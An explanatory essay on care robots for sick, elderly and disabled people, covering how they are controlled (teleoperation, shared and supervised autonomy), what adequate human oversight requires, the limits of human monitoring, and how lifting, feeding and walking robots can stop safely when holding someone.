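# Human Control of Robots That Care for Sick, Elderly and Disabled People: Safety and Jobs

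## Which robots care for people, and why their control is disputed

A care robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts, physically or socially, to help a sick, old or disabled person or the people caring for them. The term covers a toy seal that responds to stroking, a bed that turns into a wheelchair, a wheeled arm that brings a glass of water and a surgeon's robotic instruments. Governments and companies promote these machines mostly by arguing that the number of old people is growing and care services cannot hire enough workers to look after them.

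Critics fear for patients' safety and care workers' jobs. A robot strong enough to lift a frail person can also hurt them, and the person in its grip may be unable to stop it. A nursing home that buys robots may also employ fewer people. Writers usually treat these fears separately, but they are connected because care workers are also the people who would notice a robot going wrong and step in. A home that cuts its staff therefore changes who controls its robots.

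### From watching to cutting

How seriously a mistake can hurt someone depends first on what the machine does to their body. Several devices in the table have been around for years. Noel Sharkey's *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (2008) described the monitoring robot and the feeding robot, and Reuters' *Ageing Japan* shows the lifting suit in use at Shin-tomi, a nursing home in Tokyo. The last column is an inference from what each machine does, not a record of accidents.

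| What it does | A real device | Who commands it | The worst it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Mitsubishi's Wakamaru, a household robot that watches, carries messages and reminds people about medicine | Whoever sets the reminders | Miss a fall, or prompt a second dose |
| Talk | UBTECH's Wukong, a small walking robot that listens and offers comfort | The resident, by speaking | Mistake a complaint of pain for chat, so that nobody comes |
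| Fetch | Hello Robot's Stretch 4, a wheeled base with a telescoping arm | The user, by phone app, or a programmed routine | Knock someone over, or bring the wrong medicine |
| Feed | Secom's My Spoon, a table-top feeding arm | The person eating, or a helper | Offer food to someone still swallowing, who chokes |
| Move | Panasonic's Resyone, a bed of which one half becomes a wheelchair | A care worker | Trap a limb, or tip the person out |
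| Lift | The Muscle Suit, a powered frame that a care worker wears | The wearer | Fail in mid-lift, so that both people fall |
| Operate | Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, a set of robotic arms holding surgical instruments | A surgeon at a console | Kill the patient |

The Muscle Suit is a borderline case under the definition, because its wearer decides almost everything. The table includes it because a resident being carried from bed to wheelchair by a caretaker in the suit could fall as far as one carried by a humanoid robot. The danger comes from physical contact, however intelligent the machine is. For now, the machines that act on their own tend to talk to people and remind them of things, while a person commands the ones that lift and cut. The dispute is about what happens as makers give more independence to the machines in the table's lower rows.

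### Four ways of running a robot

In *teleoperation*, a human directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) describes a study at a senior-living facility in which researchers drove an earlier version of the Stretch robot with a gamepad, watched its camera feed through a web app and typed the sentences it spoke. The team added three cameras because the robot's own showed too little for remote driving, and a teleoperator can avoid only the obstacles that the cameras show.

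*Autonomy* is a robot's ability to carry out a task based on what it senses, without a human command for each action. The robot in *Co-STAR* (2026) worked autonomously for a week in the homes of people with dementia, where it delivered cognitive stimulation therapy, a structured programme of conversation and mental exercise. The researchers say theirs is the only study to have run repeated sessions autonomously in the homes of people with dementia, which suggests how new the practice is.

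Under *shared control*, the human and the robot both shape the same movement. For example, a user may steer while the robot avoids furniture. Cyberdyne's HAL lumbar exoskeleton, a motorised brace that rents for about 100,000 yen ($950) a month, adds force when the wearer begins to lift.

*Supervised autonomy* means that the robot acts by itself while a human watches and can step in. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots* describes such a plan. The robot reminds a patient to take a medicine, repeats the reminder a few times if the patient does not take it, and then alerts a caregiver elsewhere, who can intervene. The caregiver relies on this alert, so if a sensor wrongly registers the pill as taken, the caregiver will not know to step in.

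The same robot can work in several of these modes, so whether it is autonomous depends on who is using it and when. Researchers have driven Stretch with a gamepad. Its maker, Hello Robot, reports that people with severe mobility impairments command it from a phone. In one New Hampshire flat, it follows a programmed routine.

### How the dispute began

Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, published an article on the use of robots in care and war in *Science* in December 2008, when the world had an estimated 5.5 million service robots and one million industrial ones. He feared that because a robot minder keeps a child physically safe, parents might leave the child without human contact for hours or days. He says very little about robots injuring the people they look after. He thought old people also risked being left "in the exclusive care of machines". He considered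 Paro, the robotic seal that Japanese homes use as a companion, a toy that might ease relatives' guilt but would not relieve anyone's isolation.

In the military half of the article, Sharkey writes that armed forces need autonomous robots because one soldier cannot control several at once. He does not apply this to care homes, but one night nurse cannot control several robots at once either.

Two months later, on 21 and 22 February 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, brought nineteen researchers to Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI. The press learned of the meeting in July. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the coverage, including "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" in the *New York Times* and, two days later, a *New Scientist* piece on the worst that could happen. *The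 Singularity* (2009), a post on a computational complexity blog, compared the *Times* article to bad science fiction. Gizmodo quoted an investor, Chris Dixon, who said the AI researchers he knew were embarrassed by their lack of progress.

The panel's chairs did not publish their own interim account until August, after the newspaper headlines about runaway machines. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the participants were on the whole sceptical about any "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Their account touches on care robots only briefly. The panel's main contribution to the debate about care was to call for research on "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control", which includes handing a task back to a human smoothly. The panel also asked who would be liable when a semi-autonomous system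 did something costly and unforeseen, and worried about machines that appear to care and nurture when they feel nothing. Horvitz and Selman do not discuss jobs.

Japan has subsidised both the development and the purchase of care robots. Paro took more than ten years and about $20 million of government support to develop, according to its inventor in the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018). The government-funded project at Shin-tomi began in 2013 and had twenty models of robot five years later, according to The Diplomat (2018). By the 2018 fiscal year, 36 of the 47 prefectures subsidised purchases, typically paying half the cost up to 100,000 yen per robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021). The 100,000 yen maximum is a quarter of the price of a Paro and a ninth of the price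 of a Resyone bed. A national plan also aimed to raise the share of people who want to use robots in providing care from 60 to 80 per cent. On visits in 2019, however, Vogt and König found that care homes took up the devices only reluctantly (*Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*).

### Three cases from 2026

Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, live in Durham, New Hampshire, with a Stretch 4 robot they call Robbie. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times from May 2026, describes their household. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair and could not find enough home aides. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the trial of the robot, with funding from the US National Institute on Aging. A sheet on the wall lists the robot's tasks: exercise sessions,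 reminders about meals and medicine, an evening routine, and washing prompts that start only once Brian has entered the bathroom. Before the exercises, the robot asks him for a yes or a no.

Both of them like it. Brian could not remember to wash his face, and says the prompts "set me free almost". Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave him for too long. Now she goes to the shop, or to play mahjong, and leaves him with Robbie. She knows him best and could step in, but she is away during those hours, and the story does not mention whether anyone at the university is watching. Hello Robot sells the machine for $29,950, mainly to researchers and developers, and its technical sheet lists research, development and laboratory use as its current purpose, according to Fox News' *A wheeled robot may beat humanoids into your home*. The university's project had only recently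 moved from the laboratory into homes, according to *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025). This is a promising trial with a keen family, but it cannot show how the robot would do in a thousand homes without laboratory support.

The Shenzhen Nursing Home in southern China has used robots since 2019. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describes a humanoid that leads residents through tai chi, another that plays Chinese chess, a robot called Wukong that listens to an old woman's story and sums up her feelings, and a wheeled humanoid, the X Square 0755, that delivers necessities, folds clothes and tidies tables. Almost none of these tasks require the robot to touch a resident. UBTECH, which makes Wukong, says its emotional model for companion robots recognises more than twenty emotions with over 90 per cent accuracy. The newspaper's sources are the home's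 vice president, the robots' makers and market analysts, and it gives no figures for falls, faults or how many staff are in the room. The article is decent evidence that robots keep residents company in Shenzhen, but it doesn't show whether they are safe.

Giulia De Togni, who studies care robots at the University of Edinburgh, is less optimistic in Asia Times. In a Tokyo laboratory, she watched a humanoid slowly lift a mannequin from a bed, a test the engineers had repeated hundreds of times over several weeks with mixed results. For many of the demonstrations she observed, staff had cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting, whereas real care settings are crowded and people move without warning. Engineers also stood close by, ready to step in, and sometimes people controlled the robot partly or entirely from a distance.

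Her observation matters for control as well as competence, because a staged demonstration has more human supervision than a ward will have at night, and viewers overlook the engineers. Research results can mislead in the same way. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) mentions an earlier robot that gave people with dementia help as they needed it and that both patients and carers accepted. A human teleoperator was making the robot's decisions, so the patients and carers were partly accepting a person's help.

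Care workers most want help with tasks that robots struggle with in demonstrations. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 115 South Korean nursing home workers, who most wanted help with moving and transferring residents, which they also rated as their heaviest burden. A survey of 104 people aged 65 and over found the strongest demand for help with emergencies and safety, especially bathroom falls. Of this older group, 41.3 per cent thought a robot would be hard to use, 31.7 per cent disliked the idea of one touching their body, and 29.8 per cent feared that fewer people would come. The samples are small, but the demand is clear, and it pushes robots towards the tasks in the table where errors do the most harm.

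### The case that control will fail

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Care robots will act with little supervision.
2. The people they serve often cannot correct them.
3. Their errors injure.
4. Cost pressure removes the staff who could step in.
5. So human control of care robots will be inadequate.

A sceptic can support the first premise by pointing out that care robots are meant to save time, and one that needs someone beside it all day saves none. Brenda Marquis values hers because she can leave the house. The second premise has support from *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025), which tested a prototype with five people who have dementia and three professionals. The users enjoyed it, but it often failed to recognise their speech, and people with that problem cannot rely on saying "stop". *Stakeholder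 Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) notes that the ability to learn new technology declines as dementia progresses, so practice does not reliably help either.

The third premise requires only an ordinary accident. The Associated Press story warns that a humanoid could hurt a person with limited mobility by tripping. On the fourth premise, MIT Technology Review (2023) lists reducing the number of caregivers needed day to day among the aims of Japan's social robots. *Robots in aged care* adds that development can lead to a dystopian future for old people even when the engineers don't intend it.

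The sceptic's argument needs both premises, because a robot is tolerable if either its user can stop it or a nurse is nearby. The sceptic claims that the same patient will lack both safeguards on the same night.

### The optimistic reply

Optimists start with injury because they can argue that protection built into a robot beforehand removes the need for a person to step in. Aaron Edsinger, who runs Hello Robot, says that full-size humanoids are potentially dangerous when a system fails. He says his company's Stretch 4 is compact and stores little energy, which makes it "intrinsically much safer when things don't go as expected", as he says invariably happens. Edsinger has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the same press release advertises an arm and base that move twice as fast as the previous model's. At equal weight, doubling the speed quadruples the energy of a collision.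 But whatever his interest, nobody needs to stand by to stop a robot arm from crushing a hand if the arm is too weak to do so.

Optimists argue that supervision can fall somewhere between constant watching and none. Ten participants in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in certain cases of disorientation, and the study's dementia care professionals preferred a robot that recognises when to escalate. The New Hampshire plan is similar. One caregiver could then be responsible for several people and attend to whoever needs help.

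The second premise is true of some users but not others. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, says in Hello Robot's release that the controls make Stretch 4 "feel like an extension of my body" and that the robot is his only way to act on the things around him. He co-founded an organisation that promotes robots for disabled people and is speaking in the maker's publicity, so he is not a neutral witness. But a person who could previously move nothing in the room has clearly gained control. Even *Robots in aged care* acknowledges a case for robots when the people receiving care have chosen them, though it warns that designers decide which choices are available.

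The remaining dispute is about money. Optimists say that sceptics compare the robot with an attentive nurse, when the alternative is often being alone at home. In *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green reports a common version of this argument, that robots are not meant to replace human care and that talking to one is better than being lonely. *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots* (2020) adds that a robot can work at any hour and does not get irritated when someone keeps asking the same question. The predicted cuts had not happened at Shin-tomi when Reuters visited. Despite its subsidised machines, the home had reduced neither its personnel costs nor its working hours.

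## What adequate human control requires

Whether human control of care robots will fail, as the sceptic expects, depends on how much control is enough. A person has adequate control if they have the information, time, skill, authority and means to prevent or correct a harmful action, or if they have made sure in advance that the robot's design will do so. For example, a nurse might catch a robot's mistake, or an engineer might have designed the robot years earlier so that the same mistake would do no harm.

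### Five conditions, missing one at a time

Someone who means to step in can prevent harm only if all five conditions are met. This is clearest in cases where only one is missing.

In the New Hampshire plan, if a faulty pill sensor never alerts the caregiver, she lacks only *information*. The patient still misses the dose, even if the caregiver has time to help, knows what to do, needs nobody's permission and lives ten minutes away.

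Adequate human control requires *time* to act. If a lifting robot's sling comes open in front of a care worker, she can see it happen, know what to do, be allowed to do it and be strong enough to hold the resident, yet not have time to move before the resident hits the floor.

A nurse may know that the ward's blood-pressure robot has broken down and have an hour to spare, but she lacks the *skill* to take over if she has never learned to use the manual cuff in the drawer. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), Londoño, Baumann and colleagues surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. One feared that such robots would make nurses "lazier" because schools might stop teaching them to take vital signs. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes skill decay as a vicious cycle in which people who no longer practise a task cannot take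 over when the machine fails, so they come to depend on the machine even more.

The clearest cases of missing *authority* come from operating theatres. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026) reviews how surgical teams divide control of a robot. While the surgeon at the console is stitching, an assistant at the bedside handles suction, exchanges instruments and can stop the machine. If the patient starts to bleed heavily and blood covers the camera's view, the assistant may see the problem and have the time, training and instruments to deal with it, yet hesitate because nobody has settled whether she may take over. The paper concludes that even a technically capable function is unsafe while it is unclear who has the right to override it. Nobody has yet tested the paper's wider framework in practice, but this conclusion doesn't depend on it.

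Finally, a person overseeing a robot needs the *means* to intervene. Suppose a daughter looks through the camera of her father's robot and sees that it has parked across the bathroom door with him inside. She understands the fault and has the time and the right to move the robot, but she can't because the app on her phone only shows pictures.

A team can meet the five conditions jointly. For example, a night nurse might notice a fault that only a technician on the telephone knows how to fix, and the repair might need the manager's approval. Together they have control if they can reach one another before the harm occurs, so they need more time when the work is divided among more people.

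### Presence, permission and blame

A care home could mistake having a person in the room for having control of a robot. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being "in the loop" is not sufficient for control. The paper is mainly about autonomous weapons, and was written after campaigners and governments had demanded "meaningful human control" over lethal force without agreeing what it meant. Someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is present and affects the outcome, but may have too little information to judge whether to press it and no influence over more important parts of the process.

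Control also requires more than a right to override. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) notes that older people want to be able to switch a device off and disable its unprompted reminders. An off switch gives its owner the authority and means to intervene, but the owner also needs to know when to use it. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but a care home can meet such a requirement on paper with a worker who has never practised taking over.

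Blame is the easiest of the three to confuse with control, because people ask "who was in control?" when they want to know who should pay. A caregiver in Londoño and colleagues' survey asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if a robot malfunctioned during a transfer. Every home needs an answer to that question. But a court could order the manufacturer to pay for a fall that nobody at the bedside or in the factory could have prevented. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that holding people responsible when they lacked the relevant control may be unfair and hard to enforce.

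### The time test

The condition of time allows a calculation that the others don't. A person can prevent a harm only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm*

If a robot drops a resident from a height of one metre, she lands about 0.45 seconds later, at about 4.4 metres per second. These figures ignore air resistance. The time in seconds to fall *h* metres is √(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared.

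When a robot drops a 60-kilogram woman from a height of one metre, she falls 31 centimetres in the first quarter of a second. A bystander who had a firm hold of her by then, which is implausibly fast, would have to pull upwards with 1.4 times her weight to stop her in the remaining 69 centimetres. That is like holding up 87 kilograms. Real care workers need longer than a quarter of a second just to understand what they are seeing, so no bystander can control a dropped transfer, even if a rule requires someone to stand next to the robot.

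People must therefore control the drop through design and through choices they make before the lift begins. Lifting the resident only half a metre would halve the energy of the impact, though it would leave even less time to react, about 0.32 seconds. A mechanism that lowered her slowly if the motor failed would do more, because a descent of several seconds would give a nearby worker a chance to help.

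A missed medicine is at the other extreme. Suppose a resident should take a tablet at eight in the morning, and missing it will do no harm before two in the afternoon. A nurse who checks the record at noon discovers the omission four hours late, decides what to do in a minute or two and reaches the resident in ten. She passes the test with more than an hour and a half to spare, and nobody has had to watch the robot. The longest possible delay before detection is the interval between checks, so the home can work out how often somebody must check the record. It must do this separately for each medicine, since some tolerate much less delay. A mistaken second dose is a different problem, because the nurse can't take back a tablet the resident has swallowed.

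Many harms fall between these extremes. A robot rolling at half a metre per second reaches someone two metres away in four seconds. An attentive person in the room could probably stop it in time, but a person supervising several robots on a screen might be looking at another one.

### When a design counts as human control

If control lies in a robot's design, it may seem odd to call it human. A robot that has avoided dropping anyone only by luck is not under human control, even though its record is perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

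Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both requirements from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that theory, a responsible action comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that is the person's own. An agoraphobic man may see an excellent reason to go outside and help someone, but his phobia stops him from responding to it. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act, and apply both requirements to it.

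*Tracking* means that the robot responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea draws on Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. During a transfer, a robot that tracks these reasons would stop lifting if the resident were in pain and carry on if she were not. It must do both across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arose in testing.

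One of their examples shows how demanding this requirement is. A program learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A lifting robot that stops when a resident cries out could have the same flaw. If it is responding only to loudness, it will keep lifting someone who can only whimper.

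*Tracing* means that the robot's actions lead back to the understanding of at least one person who designs, deploys or uses it. That person must be in a position to know what the robot can do and what effects it may have, and to realise that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon can fail this condition without anyone meaning harm. The programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will make the difficult decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

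The same gap could easily arise in a care home. De Togni saw staff adjust the lighting before robot demonstrations. Suppose a robot misjudges distances in dim rooms, and its engineers know this but assume the home will keep the lights on. The night manager accepts full responsibility for the robot, but nobody has told her that it needs good light. Together they have what is needed to prevent an accident, but neither will do so. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to act beforehand, not just someone to blame afterwards.

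They also point out that designers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists could have its own lane. Similarly, a care home could keep a delivery robot out of the corridor while residents walk to lunch, which is much easier than teaching the robot to predict how people with walking frames will move.

The main weakness of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is that it doesn't specify whose reasons the robot must track. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator's reasons, provided that it sufficiently tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. For example, a robot might wash a resident after she refuses a bath, because the home's schedule requires it. If the manager understands the robot thoroughly and accepts responsibility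 for it, then on one reading the robot meets both of the account's conditions, even though the resident has no control over it.

They reply that only *relevant* reasons count, and that which reasons are relevant is a moral question that a definition of control can't answer. They also say that control doesn't guarantee good conduct. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon is guilty because she is in control of it. This seems right, but it means that a care home can't apply the theory until it has decided how much a resident's refusal counts. The theory also doesn't specify how reliably a robot must respond. They say this threshold depends on the robot's purpose, although they suggest that a healthcare robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a commercial one.

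### Which part of the task the machine takes over

An engineer who builds control into a robot must also choose how much of the task to automate. To guide this choice, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The table applies this division to four machines.

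| Machine | Gathers information | Analyses it | Decides | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle Suit | Care worker | Care worker | Care worker | Care worker and suit |
| Stretch, commanded by phone | User | User | User | Robot |
| Medicine reminder with alerts | Robot | Robot | Robot decides when to remind and alert | Patient takes the pill, or a caregiver steps in |
| A humanoid that lifts on its own | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

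"Autonomous" describes only the last of these machines well. The division also shows how someone can lose control while still making the final decision. A nurse who decides whether to visit a resident based on a companion robot's summary has left the gathering and analysis of information to the robot. If the summary omits a remark about chest pain, her right to decide does not protect the resident.

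Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that automation changes human work instead of simply removing it. A caregiver surveyed by Londoño and colleagues predicted such a change, writing that a robot that helps patients into bed "still has to be watched at the time of performing the action", so a worker on a busy ward could lose time. The participants had watched short videos of the robots, so their answers are expectations, not reports from wards. They liked the robots on the whole, but rated the bed-transfer robot about 0.3 points less useful on a seven-point scale than robots that deliver supplies or measure vital signs. If the caregiver is right, the worker will monitor the robot instead of lifting the patient.

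The model's four functions refined an older scale with ten levels of automation, and each function still runs from fully manual to fully automatic. Critics object that such a scale, like the one that ranks surgical robots by autonomy, implies that more automation always means less human control. Henry Evans is a counterexample, because he gained control over his room by having Stretch act for him. The model can accommodate his case, since he keeps the other three functions, but only if designers choose the level of each function separately and do not treat higher levels as the goal.

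Robots that hold people pose a more serious difficulty. A robot carrying a resident has to adjust its grip continuously as she shifts her weight. It senses, analyses, decides and acts in a loop too fast for anyone to intervene between the decision and the action. The four functions therefore describe a medicine round much better than the work of lifting a person.

### How well people watch machines

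Staff who hand work over to a robot become its monitors, and people are not very good at monitoring. Parasuraman and Riley, in an earlier review of research on automation, called over-reliance on a machine "misuse" and found that it can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. How closely people watch depends on their workload and on how reliable and consistent the machine is. This is a problem for night shifts, when one person may have a lot to do and the robot may have worked reliably for months.

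*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* separates two forms of over-trust. Complacency is expecting a machine to work without knowing whether it will. Automation bias is relying on the machine without actively checking what it does. The paper also describes a "lumberjack" effect, in which more automation makes people better at routine work but much worse at noticing and reacting to failures. The paper is theoretical and covers automated processes in general, but care work has all the conditions for these effects.

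Operators can be slow to take over when a robot gets into trouble. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novice, intermediate and experienced operators, who supervised a mobile robot that explored on its own and could step in when they thought it necessary. It measured how much of an area each covered over time. Novices tended to wait for an obvious sign, such as the robot stopping. One said, "Since it did not move for some time, I could have intervened quicker." Experienced operators let the robot run for longer and stepped in when they noticed it failing or working inefficiently. One intermediate operator found the robot stuck against a wall and waited 10 to 20 seconds, which seemed reasonable because the robot sometimes freed itself.

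Waiting was probably reasonable, since it only lost time. The same habit would have been dangerous if the robot had been pressing against a resident's leg. Even the shorter wait was more than twenty times as long as a fall from one metre takes. The signs novices relied on are also wrong for much of care work, where the harmful event may be a movement rather than a halt. Experience doesn't clearly solve this either. It seems to have made these operators more selective about stepping in, which is useful in exploration, but it also gave the robot longer to act alone.

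*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports an experiment on a choice that hospital staff might face. For each delivery, a participant decides whether to let a robot take medicines to patients' rooms by itself or to drive it there by remote control. The participant also has to count medicines, and can start straight away if the robot goes alone. The researchers set the robot to succeed in 75 per cent of its autonomous deliveries.

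A robot that fails one time in four can easily seem reliable. If each delivery is independent, the chance that the first four all succeed is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, so nearly a third of the people who let the robot go alone four times would see no failures. The problem gets worse with better machines. Suppose a lifting robot drops one person in every thousand lifts, which would be appalling. After 500 lifts, about 61 per cent of care workers would never have seen it drop anyone. Their trust would fairly reflect what they had seen, so telling them to stay alert is unlikely to be enough.

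Supervision can also hide how much effort keeps a system safe. Marano and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 72 robotic bowel operations by ten surgeons at one hospital. The junior surgeons operated under a senior colleague's direct supervision, and their patients had short-term results comparable to those of certified surgeons' patients. But the junior surgeons reported a higher mental workload and more difficulty keeping track of the situation. Someone who looked only at the patients' results might conclude that the supervisor was unnecessary.

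### Is a well-tested robot safer than a tired nurse?

Supporters of automation can use this evidence to argue that if people are such poor monitors, it makes no sense to rely on them. A nurse at the end of a night shift misreads labels and lifts badly, while a robot doesn't get tired. Many caregivers in the survey by Londoño and colleagues hoped that robots would reduce errors, physical strain and burnout. An override can also do damage by letting an exhausted person interrupt a robot that was working correctly. On this view, a home should buy the robot with the lowest failure rate and stop worrying about who is monitoring it.

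For fast harms this is largely correct. The time test has already ruled out relying on a bystander to intervene, so the resident's safety depends on how often the robot drops people, and a robot that drops them less often than nurses do is an improvement. The definition of adequate control allows such a robot, provided someone has confirmed in advance that it drops people less often.

Making sure is hard because a test measures performance only under the conditions of the test. Marano and colleagues report that a program for analysing movement data was 97.1 per cent accurate when its developers tested it on people who were not in its training data. On different tasks, its accuracy fell to between 61 and 95 per cent. A transfer robot might likewise perform well with healthy volunteers but less well with a resident who has a stiff hip and grabs the rail. Applying the tracking condition is a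 way to consider residents like her before the home buys the machine.

The comparison with a tired nurse also ignores that a nurse may catch a smaller share of the robot's errors as the robot improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot makes a dangerous medicine error in one of every 100 rounds and an attentive nurse catches 90 per cent of them. One error per 1,000 rounds then reaches a patient. The maker improves the robot so that it errs only once in every 1,000 rounds, but the nurse, who now hardly ever sees a mistake, catches only 30 per cent. Patients now suffer 0.7 errors per 1,000 rounds, only 30 per cent fewer than before, although the robot makes 90 per cent fewer. If the home then removes the nurse because of the robot's excellent record, the rate returns to one error per 1,000 rounds, the same as before the robot was improved.

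Whether human supervision can prevent harm depends on how quickly the harm happens. If a robot drops a resident while lifting them, even a rested nurse couldn't catch them, so supervision can't replace good design. With medicines, there are hours to catch a mistake, so even a tired nurse who checks the record at noon can find one that nobody thought to test for.

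## Stopping a robot safely when it is touching or carrying someone

If a robot drops a resident, nobody can catch her before she hits the floor, so her safety depends on how the robot behaves immediately after a fault. It needs a *safe state*, a condition it can enter without harming the person it is serving. This is simple for a factory robot. When a worker presses the emergency stop, the power goes off, brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays still behind its fence until a technician comes.

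A stop button that cuts a robot's power can injure a patient. If the robot's arm has no brakes, it sinks with anyone it is holding. An arm with brakes freezes in place, which can leave someone's hand trapped underneath. A two-legged robot falls over without power. Cutting the power stops a robot from doing something harmful, but it can also stop the robot from doing something the patient depends on, such as holding her up.

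### Three ways to stop

An *emergency stop* begins when a person presses a button. The machine either loses power at once or uses power to brake and loses it after stopping. A *protective stop* begins when a sensor or safety circuit detects trouble, such as a person standing too close. The motors may stay on to hold the robot in position, and the robot can resume once the person has moved. In *controlled lowering*, the robot keeps moving until the person it carries is resting on something, so this isn't strictly a stop.

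| Type of stop | What the machine does | How it can hurt the person it is holding |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Loses power, immediately or after braking | Without brakes, the load falls |
| Protective stop | Halts, often with the motors still on | A trapped hand stays trapped, or a person is left hanging |
| Controlled lowering | Descends slowly and then releases its load | The person lands on a bed rail or a wet floor |

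A care worker who sees a resident slipping will probably hit the largest button within reach. On a lifting robot, that button should make the machine hold the resident in place, and a separate, clearly marked control should lower the resident.

### Where each machine should come to rest

A *lift* with a person in its sling should first hold her in place and then lower her. Holding her needs no electricity if the lift has a brake that power keeps open and a spring closes when the power fails. Lowering her takes almost no energy because gravity pulls her down. A 60-kilogram woman one metre up has about 590 joules of potential energy, which a valve or a geared brake can release over twenty seconds. She then comes down at five centimetres per second instead of hitting the floor at 4.4 metres per second. Even raising her by a metre would take only about a hundredth of the energy in a phone battery,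 before losses in the motor. The backup supply can therefore be small, but it is hard to make sure it still works when somebody needs it, perhaps only once in five years.

Lowering the resident can also leave her on the floor if the robot stops halfway between the bed and the wheelchair. A brake that holds her in place gives a care worker time to push the wheelchair under her, as long as someone is nearby.

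A *powered exoskeleton* straps to the legs and moves the hips and knees of someone who can't walk unaided. In the middle of a step, all the wearer's weight is on one leg. If the knee motor goes limp, the leg folds, and if every joint locks, the wearer is stuck on one foot and topples. The wearer is safe when sitting down, or when standing on both feet with knees that resist bending. Stopping half a second later, after the step is finished, is therefore safer than stopping at once. To bring the wearer to a safe position, the exoskeleton needs enough reserve power to finish the step and dampers that let the knees give way slowly.

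A powered walking frame has a similar problem, because its user leans on it. The user can pitch over the top if the wheels lock suddenly, but the frame can roll away if they run free. The frame should therefore slow down gradually and then lock its wheels. Taking one second to stop from 0.8 metres per second gives the user time to stop with the frame, which rolls only 40 centimetres further.

Some wearable robots are weak enough to go limp safely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes technical rules that companies and countries can adopt. Its 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, defines a low-power wearable robot as one that its user can overpower. Whether a robot meets this definition depends on the wearer as well as the device. A care worker can push against a faulty lower-back brace, but someone with paralysed legs can't overpower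 even a weak knee motor.

A *feeding arm* should retreat. If the power fails with the spoon in someone's mouth, an arm that freezes leaves the spoon there, and an arm that sags drags it across the teeth. The person may be unable to move their neck enough to pull away. The arm therefore needs enough reserve power to withdraw along the path it came by. Because the person may have bitten down on the spoon, the arm must withdraw gently, and the spoon should come loose from it before damaging a tooth. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times describes a less risky arrangement, in which the Stretch 4 robot holds out a bottle and the person drinks through a straw. The drinker decides when to swallow and only has to let go of the straw to stop. None of these measures helps someone who is choking on food already in the throat and urgently needs somebody in the room, even if the arm has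 stopped safely.

### A humanoid can't just switch off

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) point out that such a robot may topple even when its brakes have locked every joint. They say the average current humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and warn that one could trap a toddler or an elderly person beneath it.

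In a rough calculation, a robot that falls like a rigid pole already tilted by five degrees reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at nearly 7 metres per second. That is enough time for a healthy adult who notices immediately to step aside, but not for someone with a walking frame. Real robots bend as they fall, so these figures are only a guide.

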